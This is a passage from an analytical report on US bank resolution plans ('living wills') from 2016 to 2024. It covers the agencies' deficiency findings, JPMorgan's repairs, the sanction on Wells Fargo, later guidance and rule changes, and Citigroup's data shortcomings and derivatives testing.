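The agencies required JPMorgan to set triggers for passing information up to senior managers and directors, for preparing to file for bankruptcy, and for filing. At a minimum, JPMorgan had to base the triggers on measures of capital, liquidity and market conditions, and include its forecasts of what the subsidiaries would need after the filing. To use invented numbers, a bank might decide that managers must alert the board when liquid assets fall to twice the forecast need, and that the board must meet to consider filing when they fall to 1.2 times the need. The agencies left JPMorgan to choose and justify the levels.

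By October, JPMorgan had to amend its playbooks "or include a project plan to amend" them, so a schedule was enough to meet this part of the order. For liquidity, however, it had to show that it had already developed and implemented the new model.

### Sorting the sixteen deficiencies

The other four letters raised many of the same issues. Appendix A of the Federal Reserve and FDIC's assessment summarizes sixteen deficiencies across the five banks, arranged by bank and subject. The sorting below, by each deficiency's main fault, is this report's own.

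| Main fault | Number | Deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecific text | 5 | Triggers (Bank of America, JPMorgan); criteria for legal structure (JPMorgan, State Street, Wells Fargo) |
| Unsupported assumptions | 3 | Bridge bank strategy (Bank of New York Mellon); shrinking the trading business (JPMorgan); capital levels (State Street) |
| Capabilities not yet built | 7 | Liquidity models (Bank of America, JPMorgan, State Street); shared services (Bank of New York Mellon, State Street, Wells Fargo); applying the criteria for legal structure (Bank of New York Mellon) |
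| Factual error | 1 | Financial projections (Wells Fargo) |

Wells Fargo's plan had both unspecific text and a missing capability. In their letter to the bank, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) objected that its criteria for legal structure were not specific enough to apply consistently. Its accompanying "Guiding Principles" were mainly commercial, and Wells Fargo had no adequate way of deciding which should prevail. Those were mostly faults in the text. But Wells Fargo also hadn't finished identifying the services that its critical operations shared. Better wording could not fix that, because someone had to go through the bank and find out which systems, staff and contracts each operation used. The agencies warned Wells Fargo and State Street that it would not be enough to state that all critical services came from within the "bank chain", meaning the insured bank and its own subsidiaries.

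As Cleary Gottlieb explains, Bank of New York Mellon's main strategy assumed that two of its insured banks would fail at the same time and that the FDIC would merge them into a single bridge bank. The agencies doubted that both would fail together, because one had a much larger equity cushion than the other. They let the bank either resolve their concerns or choose another strategy.

State Street assumed that it could carry out its strategy with less capital than the agencies thought it would need. The agencies told it to produce a projection that met the regulatory standard for a "well-capitalized" bank, a rare case in which they could cite an existing number.

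The only factual error was in Wells Fargo's plan. The plan had to start with the failure of its main bank, but in the original figures the bank had too many liquid assets, declining too slowly, for the failure to make sense. Wells Fargo also had to make substantial changes to the projections behind its "least-cost test", the analysis of which resolution method would cost the deposit insurance fund least. It sent in corrected figures before the agencies reached their verdict, but they still found a deficiency because they took the mistakes as a sign that nobody had checked the plan properly. To fix the deficiency, Wells Fargo needed a quality control process.

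### How far "vague" explains the rejections

Vagueness was the main fault in five of the sixteen deficiencies, though that count depends on some close calls. The deficiency in Bank of America's triggers could instead be classed as a missing capability, because the bank had also made too little progress on a formal arrangement for supporting its subsidiaries. That would reduce the count to four. JPMorgan's liquidity deficiency was partly about missing forecasts, and Wells Fargo had given too little detail about the regional units it planned to divide its bank into. Including those two would raise the count from five to seven. Even then, most of the deficiencies were mainly about something else.

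Four of the five rejected plans, all but Bank of New York Mellon's, had at least one deficiency of this type. Regulators did not reject any plan for vagueness alone.

The agencies also tolerated vagueness when less depended on the vague part of a plan. All six banks that planned to put only the holding company into bankruptcy had some weakness in their playbooks or triggers, but the agencies jointly called it a deficiency at only two, Bank of America and JPMorgan. Goldman Sachs had a similar problem to JPMorgan's: its triggers did not lead to specific actions, and its directors' playbook offered only "general and subjective considerations" about when to act. But the agencies noted in the Goldman Sachs letter that the bank had already placed cash in its main operating subsidiaries, so less depended on the directors sending money at the right moment. They called the same mechanisms critical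 at JPMorgan because the bank relied on moving large sums at the last minute. The FDIC still considered Goldman's triggers a deficiency.

Vague text was often a sign of unfinished work. Before a bank can commit to filing for bankruptcy when its liquidity falls to a certain level, it has to work out what that level should be. That requires a model of how much cash each subsidiary would use, and neither JPMorgan nor Bank of America had an adequate one. If the agencies had told the banks only to write more specific triggers, the banks could have picked numbers more or less at random. Requiring triggers based on forecasts of those cash needs made that less likely.

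Some of the required repairs were more specific than others. Most of the order on liquidity is precise enough that two reviewers could check it and agree. The order on legal structure leaves much more room for argument, because it requires criteria that are "clear and actionable" and promote the "best alignment" of subsidiaries and business lines. The agencies probably couldn't have specified the right structure for a group with thousands of subsidiaries, but their instruction for fixing vague criteria was itself partly vague.

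### The response

The rejected banks did not publicly contest the decision. State Street (2016) promised to address its deficiencies by October and said it had kept improving its plan since filing it. The legal warnings at the end of its statement listed possible difficulty in "interpreting and addressing regulatory expectations" among the reasons it might not succeed. Companies routinely include such warnings, but banks had told GAO about much the same difficulty in the earlier rounds.

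The Financial Services Forum (2016), the trade group for the largest banks, was more defensive. It called the process iterative and said that banks would work on the "technical shortcomings" the agencies had found. "Technical" understates a bank's inability to show that its subsidiaries would have enough cash. The Forum added that capital in the financial system had doubled and liquidity had tripled over six years. Those increases are relevant to whether a bank will fail, but the agencies were asking what would happen after it failed.

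Critics on the other side doubted that better plans would be enough. AFR (2016), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, welcomed the decision but had "major doubts" that the largest banks could become safe to fail without significant downsizing. It also mistakenly thought that the decision had started the two-year clock for breaking up the banks, which starts only when the agencies impose restrictions on a bank that has failed to fix its plan.

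Thomas Hoenig (2016), the FDIC's vice chairman, questioned the strategy that most of the banks had chosen. He argued that it relies heavily on long-term debt to absorb losses and gives banks an excuse to hold less equity. He thought that if one large, heavily indebted bank failed, people would immediately doubt the others. A bank could fix every deficiency listed in its letter without answering that objection, because the agencies review how each plan would handle the failure of a single bank.

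Cleary Gottlieb, whose clients include companies that file these plans, had a more mixed view. The firm thought that focusing on specific gaps was better than making banks resubmit huge volumes of information that soon went out of date. But it considered the letters, together with new guidance issued the same day, the most prescriptive and intrusive supervision yet. Its most interesting objection was to fixed triggers. If a bank must automatically move capital when a number falls below a set level, the move could alarm the market and make the crisis worse. Managers might also need to do something that nobody had foreseen.

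This is a drawback of being specific, but the letters left banks more flexibility than the objection implies. JPMorgan could choose its own trigger levels, and some triggers only had to bring information to the directors so that they could "potentially" act. Leaving every decision to managers is also dangerous, as Lehman's collapse showed.

The firm also expected many of the improvements to take longer than the five months remaining. Even so, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) announced in December that four of the five banks had adequately fixed their deficiencies, but Wells Fargo had not.

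Cleary Gottlieb also complained that the agencies had not precisely defined "deficiency" or "shortcoming", although much depends on which one they use. The agencies did define both in Appendix A, much as they later did in their joint rule. A deficiency could undermine a plan's feasibility, while a shortcoming only raises questions about it.

These definitions set out the consequences of each label, but they don't help a bank much to predict which label a weakness will get. Almost any weakness that raises questions about whether a plan is feasible could also undermine it. The clearest difference is procedural, since a weakness is a deficiency only if both agencies agree that it is. One agency considered three weaknesses in Goldman Sachs's plan serious enough to reject it, but they counted as shortcomings because the other agency disagreed. The agencies themselves mislabeled one of Morgan Stanley's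 shortcomings as a deficiency and had to reissue their letter to the bank.

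## October 2016 to April 2017: revised plans and the sanction on Wells Fargo

The five banks whose plans were rejected had until 1 October 2016 to file targeted submissions on their fixes, which counted as their whole resolution plans for that year. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's (2016) letter to Wells Fargo also required a separate public section explaining what the bank had done about its deficiencies. Because the feedback letters had been made public, outsiders could compare a bank's account of its fixes with the regulators' list of faults.

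As in earlier rounds, staff could not tell a bank in advance whether it had done enough, which the Federal Reserve confirmed in its published answers to the banks' questions. A bank therefore had one attempt before it risked a penalty.

### JPMorgan's repairs

JPMorgan Chase claimed in its *Resolution Plan Public Filing* (2016) that it had remedied all four of its deficiencies. Some of the fixes were new documents or calculations, while others changed where the group kept its money, what its contracts required, or which companies belonged to it.

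| Fault found in April | New text or analysis | Changes to money, contracts or structure | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | Two improved models, with daily forecasts for each material entity | More cash in subsidiaries and in a central reserve; simpler lending within the group | Automating the models |
| Criteria for legal structure | Rewritten criteria, with measures for applying them | Merger of two American brokerages; decision to remove several companies above the British brokerage | Reviewing the other subsidiaries; carrying out the removals |
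| Options for selling businesses | Sixteen candidates for sale, each with a playbook and a data room | None needed to meet the order | Separate accounts for businesses it might list on the stock market |
| Derivatives | Estimated cost of an 18-month wind-down; credit rating playbooks for three subsidiaries | More than half of the derivatives between the British brokerage and the main bank's London branch removed | More detailed analysis of contracts within the group |
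| Triggers | Capital and liquidity thresholds tied to specific actions | New intermediate holding company; binding agreement to support subsidiaries | Triggers for the remaining material entities |

The liquidity models followed the agencies' instructions closely. They assume that all three major rating agencies downgrade the group to below investment grade on the first day of the crisis. For the period after the bankruptcy filing, JPMorgan calculated what each material entity would need as follows:

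minimum liquidity = cash needed to operate without disruption + highest cumulative net outflow

Suppose a subsidiary needs $3 billion to operate and loses a net $2 billion a day for the first five days after the filing, after which money starts to come back. Its cumulative outflow peaks at $10 billion, so it needs $13 billion in total. JPMorgan's old forecast covered only the first three days and would have shown an outflow of $6 billion.

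JPMorgan also changed how money moved around the group. It replaced some overnight loans between its companies with longer ones and cut out companies that had only passed loans along. It moved some deposits from the main bank's London branch to New York, which should reduce the amount a foreign regulator could trap.

The biggest change went beyond what the agencies had demanded by October. To fix the governance deficiency, JPMorgan only had to connect its directors' playbooks to triggers. It did that, but it also created an intermediate holding company, JPMC Holdings, which would have no outside creditors. Under a contract that took effect on 1 October, the arrangement works like this:

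1. While the group is healthy, the parent transfers most of its assets to JPMC Holdings, including its stakes in nearly all subsidiaries except the main bank.
2. When the parent is about to file for bankruptcy, JPMC Holdings and the main bank must give any material entity the capital and cash it lacks. The main bank supports its own subsidiaries first, as far as it can afford to.
3. After the filing, JPMC Holdings and the main bank pass to a new company, owned by a trust for the parent's creditors. JPMC Holdings can then go on supporting the subsidiaries.

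The agencies had worried in April that the directors would act too late. Under the contract, the directors no longer have to decide in the middle of a crisis whether to support each subsidiary. The early transfer also makes a lawsuit by the parent's creditors less likely to succeed. If a parent gives away its cash days before going bankrupt, its creditors may argue that it has unfairly put the money out of their reach, but that is harder to argue if the parent was clearly solvent when it made the transfer.

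Most of this transfer had not yet happened on the filing date, but JPMorgan expected to finish it by the end of the year. In its July 2017 plan, JPMorgan reported that the new company and the support agreement were in place.

The triggers are fairly strict. JPMorgan defined several stages between normal business and bankruptcy, and crossing any one capital or liquidity threshold sets off the actions for that stage. A sharp fall in the share price only alerts senior risk officers. The last triggers lead to a board meeting to vote on bankruptcy, so the directors still make that decision.

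The changes to the sale options were mostly paperwork, but useful. In April 2016 the agencies had called JPMorgan's discussion of buyers generic. By October it had assessed potential buyers and valued, under different market conditions, each of the sixteen businesses it might sell. It had also filled an electronic data room for each one with contracts, employee lists and technology inventories, so that a buyer could start examining the business at once. JPMorgan planned to update the rooms every year, so in a sudden crisis some of the information could be months old. The "expert analysis" behind the list came from the group's own investment bankers, who know the market for financial companies well but were assessing their employer's plan.

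JPMorgan estimated that it could wind down 95 percent of its investment bank's derivatives portfolio in 18 months, the longest period the agencies allowed. It concluded that the rest, mostly long-dated interest rate contracts, would not threaten the financial system. The estimate depends on other dealers agreeing to take over some of the contracts soon after JPMorgan fails. JPMorgan allowed for this by assuming stressed prices, which is reasonable, but nobody can know whether enough buyers would exist at those prices.

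### What an outsider could check

An outsider could most easily check the changes to JPMorgan's legal structure, because company mergers and closures show up in public records. Most of the other repairs are much harder to verify. JPMorgan's public account does not give dollar amounts for its liquidity repairs or the levels of its triggers.

Even the published numbers are hard to interpret. For example, JPMorgan reported that its British brokerage already held more than 100 percent of the capital and liquidity it was projected to need in a resolution. The bank could have reached that figure by adding resources or by lowering the projection. Outsiders could not see the projection, so they had to rely on the agencies, which could read the confidential part of the plan.

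### The December decisions

On 13 December, the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase and State Street had adequately fixed their deficiencies (*Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). Both boards voted unanimously. The decision covered only the deficiencies found in April, and the agencies would judge the full plans due in July 2017 separately.

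Bank of New York Mellon passed partly by dropping the bridge bank plan that the agencies had doubted and switching to a single point of entry strategy.

Wells Fargo had fixed one of its three deficiencies, the lack of quality control that had let errors into its 2015 plan. Its *2016 Resolution Plan Submission* (2016) reported that the bank had more than doubled the staff of its resolution planning office, put its chief financial officer in charge of the committee overseeing the work, and set up a dedicated audit team. The agencies accepted those changes, but not its fixes for the other two deficiencies, in shared services and legal structure.

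### What Wells Fargo had left undone

Wells Fargo had done a lot of work on shared services. It had cataloged them in 19 categories, such as human resources and technology. For each critical service, it recorded which company provided it, which parts of the bank used it, and which staff, buildings and software it required. The April letter had asked for that information and had also asked the bank to use it in its criteria for legal structure.

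Wells Fargo believed it had done this too, but the agencies disagreed. *The Long Journey to "Adequate"* (Fauver, 2017), a law review note, records that they cleared the deficiency the following April because the bank had integrated its map of services into the criteria and the work of applying them. That suggests the main problem in December was that the map was not connected to the criteria or their application.

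The criteria were also still too vague. Wells Fargo had promised to monitor the size, growth, risk and geographic reach of its main businesses and companies. But the agencies objected in the December letter that the bank had not explained how it would evaluate what it found or what it would do in response (quoted in American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*).

The bank had also postponed much of the work. According to American Banker's *Why Wells Failed Its Second Living Will Test*, the agencies would not accept a plan to "eventually take the initial steps" toward identifying the necessary actions by the first quarter of 2017. Fauver adds that the bank's proposals for applying the criteria called for "additional research and further assessments" and that its descriptions did not address the particular risks of its bridge bank strategy.

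JPMorgan hadn't finished applying its criteria either. It had reviewed only some of its material entities by October, and gave itself until July 2017 to review the rest of the group. But it had already used the criteria to decide which companies to merge or remove. Wells Fargo had run a pilot, which it thought helped show that the criteria were "clear and actionable", but it reported no merger or closure as a result. The agencies apparently tolerated unfinished work if it had started to change the bank.

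A careful reader of the two public sections could have noticed this difference in October, but probably couldn't have predicted the verdicts from it. Both banks claimed to have fixed everything and described their new criteria in much the same words the agencies had used in April.

### Why Wells Fargo failed again

American Banker's anonymous sources offered three explanations. One was that Wells Fargo had assigned too few people to the work. The bank's figures give this some support, since it expected to double its planning office again over the following six to 12 months, after the October deadline.

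Wells Fargo was also dealing with a scandal over its sales practices. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank after employees had opened about two million accounts that customers had not authorized, and its chief executive stepped down in October. The scandal may well have distracted managers in the last weeks before the deadline, but it cannot explain why the 2015 plan was so weak.

The third explanation was that regulators disliked Wells Fargo's strategy. After Bank of New York Mellon switched, Wells Fargo was the only one of the eight large American banks still planning for "multiple point of entry", in which the main bank and the holding company go through separate proceedings. Senior officials denied favoring one strategy over another.

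Later events mostly support the officials. Wells Fargo's report for the first quarter of 2017, which Fauver cites, still named multiple point of entry as its preferred strategy, and the agencies cleared the bank that April. The same report described plans for an intermediate holding company and a support agreement, so Wells Fargo was adopting some of the arrangements that other banks used for single point of entry. Its strategy also gave it more to prove, because it planned to sell regional parts of its main bank and had to show that each sale would leave critical services running.

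### The sanction

From 13 December 2016, the agencies barred Wells Fargo from establishing foreign banks or branches and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. They gave it until 31 March 2017 to submit another revision and set out two further steps:

- If that revision was inadequate, they would cap the assets of its non-bank companies and its brokerages at their levels on 30 September 2016.
- If the deficiencies remained on 13 December 2018, they might order the bank to sell assets or businesses.

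The proposed cap used a past date, so Wells Fargo could not get around it by expanding those businesses before March.

The immediate restrictions did not affect most of Wells Fargo's business. Its main bank and that bank's subsidiaries held about 90 percent of the group's assets, and foreign loans made up only about 3 percent. It could keep taking deposits and making loans in the United States. But the restrictions stopped a kind of expansion that Wells Fargo had been pursuing. In August 2016 it had completed the purchase of a finance business in Australia and New Zealand from GE Capital, and in October it had bought Analytic Investors, an investment manager.

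The restrictions also matched the problem the agencies had found. In their April letter, the agencies had worried that Wells Fargo's loose criteria would let it become harder to take apart as it expanded into new activities and places. A ban on expanding abroad and buying non-bank companies kept the problem from growing while the bank fixed its criteria. Unlike a higher capital requirement, though, the ban did little to make the bank less likely to fail.

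### The limits lifted

In January 2017, Wells Fargo (2017) announced that Richard Yorke, who had run its international business, would take on a special assignment for the resubmission, developing a revised plan for overseeing the group's legal entities. He would work closely with the chief executive and chief financial officer.

The bank filed its revision in March. On 24 April, the Federal Reserve and FDIC declared both remaining deficiencies fixed and lifted the restrictions (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). The restrictions had lasted a little over four months, and the cap never took effect. If Wells Fargo filed on the last permitted day, the agencies reviewed the revision in less than four weeks. That was far quicker than their reviews of the early full plans, but a submission about two deficiencies also takes much less work to review.

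The public learned little about what had changed. The agencies found that the criteria were now "clear, actionable, and promote the best alignment of legal entities and business lines". This repeats their order from a year earlier almost word for word, and an outsider can't learn from it what the new criteria were. Fauver reports that the Federal Reserve also refused to clarify the bank's strategy, and concludes that what had persuaded the agencies remained unclear.

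### What made the banks comply

Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies without being sanctioned, so they needed at most the threat of a sanction. The threat's effect is hard to isolate because the agencies rejected the plans, published the letters and gave detailed orders on the same day in April 2016.

The detailed orders clearly shaped the repairs. JPMorgan's daily forecasts, its 18-month wind-down and its new criteria on recapitalizing subsidiaries all match specific demands in its letter. But instructions alone had achieved less before. The agencies privately told each bank what to work on in 2014 and 2015, and five of the eight plans that followed still failed. The 2016 orders were more exact and set a firm deadline, with a penalty for missing it. Combining exact instructions with an enforced deadline probably achieved more than either would have alone.

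Publicity is the weakest explanation for Wells Fargo's eventual success. The agencies had publicly rejected its plan in April, and the accounts scandal brought months of bad press, yet its revised plan still failed in December. Publicity may have mattered more to the other four banks, each of which had to worry about being the only one to fail twice.

The timing makes the sanction look more effective. Wells Fargo failed in October, lost some of its freedom to expand in December, and satisfied the agencies by April. But three other things happened over the same months:

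- The agencies explained in the December letter what was still missing, so the bank also had better instructions.
- It had six more months than the other banks, and had already scheduled some of the work for early 2017.
- Another regulator was putting pressure on it. In the OCC's *Statement Regarding Revocation of Relief to Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2016), published in November, the OCC withdrew the main bank's access to fast approval for certain applications and tightened its control over senior appointments.

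The sanction probably sped up the work, since within weeks the bank assigned a senior executive to one of the two unresolved problems. One case isn't enough to tell by how much, because nobody knows what Wells Fargo would have filed in March if the same letter had come without the restrictions.

The case shows that the two agencies were willing to use their power under Section 165(d) to restrict a bank, which they had never done before. It is weaker evidence that they would do so again, because Wells Fargo was in disgrace at the time and restricting it carried little political risk, although a senior official said the decision had nothing to do with the scandal. The case also doesn't show how a bank would respond to an order to sell part of itself, since Wells Fargo complied 20 months before the agencies could have issued one.

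In December 2017, Wells Fargo announced that the agencies had reviewed its new full plan and found no deficiencies (Wells Fargo, 2017).

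## 2016 to 2024: common guidance, longer intervals and tests of what banks can do

On the day the agencies rejected five plans in April 2016, they also told all eight large American banks what they expected in their next plans, due in July 2017. The FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Guidance for 2017 §165(d) Annual Resolution Plan Submissions By Domestic Covered Companies* covers capital, liquidity, governance mechanisms, operations, legal structure, and derivatives and trading. In much of it, the agencies asked every bank to make a change they had ordered at one bank.

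For example, the three strict liquidity rules in JPMorgan's letter, on how to count cash held in different parts of the group, now applied to all the banks. The agencies also extended State Street's capital order to the other banks. After the parent failed, subsidiaries covered by capital rules had to meet the "well-capitalized" standard, and other subsidiaries needed roughly the capital that an investment-grade credit rating usually requires.

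Every plan now depended on estimates of how much capital and liquidity each material entity would need after the parent filed for bankruptcy. A bank that gets these estimates wrong may file too late.

### Triggers, from one letter to eight plans

In 2014 the agencies asked each bank to identify triggers that would make its directors act in time. In the 2016 letter to JPMorgan they went further, listing the decisions that needed triggers and the kinds of measurement to use. The guidance issued that day extends those demands to all eight banks. Each bank needs, among others, triggers for giving subsidiaries capital and cash before the parent files for bankruptcy, and for funding them afterward if the strategy depends on it. Each trigger must go off early enough to leave time for sending money to subsidiaries, drafting the bankruptcy petition and holding board meetings. For liquidity, that amounts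 to a simple sum:

trigger level ≥ liquidity needed after the filing + (expected daily outflow × days needed to prepare)

Suppose the subsidiaries will need $50 billion after the filing, the group is losing $4 billion a day, and the lawyers need five days to prepare the petition. The trigger for starting that work then has to be at least $70 billion.

As with JPMorgan, the agencies left each bank to choose its own numbers, as long as they followed from its forecasts.

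The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2019) repeated this passage almost word for word when they revised the guidance. The guidance mattered particularly for Goldman Sachs. In 2016 only the FDIC had considered the bank's vague triggers a deficiency, but both agencies now expected specific ones.

Banks base their forecasts on a severe recession scenario from the Federal Reserve's stress tests. One commenter on the revision worried that in a milder or different crisis, these forecasts could overstate what the subsidiaries needed and push a bank into a bankruptcy it could have avoided. The agencies replied that a bank should be able to change its assumptions to match actual conditions. They called this ability "a meaningful safeguard", but Citigroup later turned out to lack it.

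### What the agencies dropped and kept in 2019

The 2016 guidance left older documents in force except where it replaced them. By 2018, a bank therefore had to consult the 2013 guidance, its own letters from 2014 and 2016, the staff comments of February 2015, and staff answers to common questions, which the Federal Reserve and FDIC gave the banks in 2016 and published later. In the 2019 revision, the agencies combined what still applied into one document and canceled the rest, as banks had asked.

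Within three years, the agencies had dropped some of the demands they made of JPMorgan in 2016. They no longer wanted playbooks for dealing with credit rating agencies, or a separate analysis of an active wind-down of derivatives. One commenter argued that keeping a live data room for every business a bank might sell cost more than it was worth. The agencies now asked only that a bank be able to fill a data room quickly, and said they expected to test this by requesting selected documents within a set time.

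The agencies were less flexible about cash. Several banks had signed support agreements like JPMorgan's, and commenters argued that these reduced the need to place money in each subsidiary beforehand. The agencies called the agreements an "imperfect substitute". Nobody had tested one in a real failure, and a foreign regulator is more likely to cooperate if it already controls a known amount of money than if it has to trust a promise of money from the US. But the agencies also acknowledged that too much cash placed abroad could be stuck there when another subsidiary needed it.

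All eight banks, including Wells Fargo, now planned to put only the holding company into bankruptcy. Commenters asked the agencies to acknowledge this single point of entry strategy as credible. The agencies declined because the strategy was also untested and they did not want to favor one strategy over another.

### Whether the guidance is really law

When a US agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and respond to them. The agencies did that for their 2011 rule on resolution plans, but they didn't seek comment on the guidance for the eight banks until 2018, two years after telling the banks to follow it. This led to the objection that they were making law without following the required process.

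The 2016 guidance reads like a set of requirements. Cleary Gottlieb thought the guidance and the feedback letters were moving toward making banks show, at an "almost step-by-step" level, that they could carry out their plans. The agencies also warned in the guidance that they might jointly find a plan not credible if it did not satisfactorily address the listed problems.

In 2019 the Federal Reserve and FDIC responded to commenters who had called their expectations "requirements". They wrote that the guidance does not have "the force and effect of law" and only describes the agencies' expectations, priorities and general views. But they kept the threat in the revised guidance. When a commenter on the 2019 rule suggested writing the guidance into the rule, the agencies replied that this was unnecessary because the guidance was not binding.

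Formally, the agencies are right, since they cannot reject a plan just for departing from the guidance. They have to conclude that it fails the statutory test, and a bank can argue that its own method works just as well. In practice, few banks would risk departing from the guidance, because ignoring the passage on triggers, for example, could easily lead to a deficiency finding.

The agencies have answered part of the objection by taking comments. They made several changes after the 2018 consultation and promised to seek comment on future guidance too. They will not seek comment on feedback letters to individual banks, which is reasonable because each letter concerns one bank's faults. But the 2016 guidance shows how easily a demand in one of these letters can be extended to all the banks the guidance covers.

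Another practical argument for guidance is that it is easier to change than a rule. The agencies could drop the data rooms by revising the guidance. When commenters in the same consultation asked for plans to be due every two years instead of every year, the agencies said this would require amending the rule.

### Plans every two years

They made that amendment in the 2019 rule. The eight largest American banks now file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a shorter "targeted" one, so each files a full plan only once every four years. Smaller banks file every three years. Those with substantial American operations also alternate between full and targeted plans, while 53 foreign banks with limited American operations mostly report changes.

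A targeted plan covers capital, liquidity and the method for recapitalizing subsidiaries. It must also describe any major changes since the last plan and answer questions the agencies sent the bank at least 12 months in advance.

The Federal Reserve and FDIC made the change mainly because a year was too short for both their review and the bank's response. GAO had given this reason in 2016, and the agencies now agreed with it in the rule itself. They had already been postponing deadlines for several rounds, so the rule mostly made an existing practice official. It also commits them to send feedback within 12 months, barring exceptional circumstances, so a bank on the two-year cycle normally has a year to respond.

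Cost was another reason. The agencies estimated that the rule would cut the work for all filers from about 1,066,000 hours a year to 426,000, and save $36 million in wages. The eight largest American banks account for about half the reduction. Judging by the same figures, each had been spending roughly 119,000 hours on a plan, or 13 times the agencies' 2011 estimate for a first full plan.

Several commenters thought the rule weakened a safeguard that no downturn had yet tested. They argued that banks can change quickly, so a plan could go out of date long before the bank filed the next one. One commenter pointed out that a targeted plan leaves out how a bank books its derivatives, its limits on trading exposure and its relationships with trading partners.

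The agencies replied that a targeted plan must cover such matters if they have changed materially. A bank must also notify them within 45 days of a material merger or a fundamental change of strategy, and they can ask for an update at any time. These powers would help less with a bank that gradually becomes more complicated than with one that changes suddenly through a big acquisition, because the agencies would first have to notice the gradual change and then agree to act. They must also give 12 months' notice to require a full plan instead of a targeted one. The agencies conceded that fewer and shorter plans "could potentially reduce" how well prepared banks are.

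The critics won one change to the draft rule. The draft let a bank ask to leave parts out of a full plan, and the request would succeed unless both agencies rejected it. A commenter warned that information could be lost simply because two agencies find it hard to act together. Under the final rule, a request fails unless both agencies approve it, and the eight largest American banks cannot make one.

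The rule also defines "deficiency" and "shortcoming", with almost no change from the definitions the agencies published in 2016. The agencies reported only one comment on this part of the rule, and it supported the 90-day deadline for fixing deficiencies.

### The results from 2017 to 2024

The agencies did not jointly find a deficiency at any of the eight banks in the next four rounds. They did find shortcomings in every round:

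| Plans due | Results announced | Length of review | Banks with shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | December 2017 | 5½ months | Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo |
| July 2019 | December 2019 | 5½ months | Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, State Street, Wells Fargo |
| July 2021 | November 2022 | Almost 17 months | Citigroup |
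| July 2023 | June 2024 | Almost 12 months | Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase |

In 2017 the agencies said the banks had made significant progress, for example by changing their corporate structures so that investors could bear losses in an orderly way. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017), all eight banks still had more to do in four areas: derivatives, payment systems, moving cash within the group, and placing capital in subsidiaries to absorb losses.

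Two years later, the main problem was unreliable data. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies find no deficiencies in resolution plans from the largest banks* (2019) reports that six banks could not reliably produce the figures they would need under stress, including measures of capital and liquidity at their subsidiaries. Without those figures, a bank cannot tell whether it has reached a trigger, even if it has defined the trigger precisely.

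All six had fixed this by their next plans, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022). That review took almost 17 months, although the 2019 rule normally allows 12, and the announcement does not explain the delay. The banks then had about seven months until their 2023 plans were due.

The process was similar for four large European banks. In March 2017, the Federal Reserve (2017) announced guidance for Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS and moved the deadline for their next plans to July 2018. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2018) found no deficiencies in those plans, but all four plans had shortcomings in how the banks' American operations would communicate and coordinate with the foreign parent under stress. The agencies also reported that Credit Suisse had trouble estimating how much cash its American holding company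 would need.

The number of American banks with shortcomings went from four to six to one and back to four. It is hard to read a trend into these counts because the agencies looked at different things in each round, and the 2021 plans were targeted ones. It is more telling that banks usually fixed their shortcomings by the next plan. The four banks criticized in 2017 had fixed theirs by 2019, and the six criticized in 2019 had by 2021. Citigroup's shortcoming from the 2021 plan was the first to remain open after another full round.

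### From judging documents to testing banks

As the plans improved, the agencies became more interested in whether a bank could carry out its plan. They announced in 2019 that they would focus on testing in the next review, and in 2022 that they would expand the testing. Hsu (2022), then the acting head of the OCC and a member of the FDIC's board, wrote, "Resolvability is about capabilities, not just passing a paper test."

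The rule gives the agencies a legal basis for such tests. It requires a bank to provide any information and access to staff that the agencies jointly consider necessary to judge whether the bank's plan is credible and whether the bank could carry it out.

One test concerned collateral, the assets a borrower pledges to a lender. A failing bank's lenders and trading partners are likely to ask for more of it, so the bank needs to know what it has pledged, to whom, and what it still has available. Under the guidance, a bank should be able to trace individual securities by the next day. When the agencies reviewed Citigroup's 2023 plan, they tested whether the bank's everyday processes could handle changed conditions like those that might arise in a resolution. Citigroup passed, according to their feedback letter (Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2024).

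A test like this can reveal problems that a reviewer would miss in a document, because the bank has only just received the scenario and can't spend months preparing the numbers and checking them by hand, as it can for its plan. But the agencies discuss areas of focus with the bank in advance, and they test its systems in calm conditions. They cannot test whether a foreign regulator would let cash leave or whether anyone would buy the bank's derivatives.

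The agencies also want banks to test themselves. They told Citigroup to develop an "assurance framework", a regular process for identifying the abilities its strategy depends on, checking that they work, and reporting any that don't. The bank had already run some simulations and tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imaginary crisis, but the agencies thought its testing needed further development.

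Written plans still mattered. For the 2025 round, the agencies asked each bank to address contingency planning and the foreign government actions its strategy would need. The first question in Citigroup's letter was how the bank would keep its critical operations going if it had much less capital and cash than it needed after filing for bankruptcy. The question is sensible because good triggers are supposed to prevent that situation but might fail.

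### Citigroup

Regulators had been concerned about Citigroup's data for years. In October 2020 the OCC ordered Citigroup's main bank to overhaul its risk management, data governance and internal controls, and the Federal Reserve also took enforcement action. In November 2022 the agencies found that the same weaknesses affected Citigroup's resolution plan.

The agencies told Citigroup that poor data governance could make key figures late or inaccurate, including ones its resolution strategy depended on, according to CNBC's *Citigroup faulted by U.S. banking regulators for poor data management*. They called this a shortcoming and gave the bank until the end of January 2023 to submit a plan for fixing it. Citigroup said in its *Citi Statement on 2021 Resolution Plan* (2022) that it was "completely committed" to fixing the shortcoming and was investing heavily in its data.

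The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another regulator, already wanted a tougher verdict and said he would have supported calling the weakness a deficiency (CFPB, 2022).

#### The derivatives test

During the review of the 2023 plan, the agencies asked Citigroup to simulate winding down its derivatives and other trading positions under conditions that differed from those in its plan. It had to do this twice, in a "fast run" with only a short time and a "slow run" with longer, so that it could check the results through its normal procedures. The agencies wanted to know whether the bank could produce accurate figures quickly if a crisis differed from the one in its plan.

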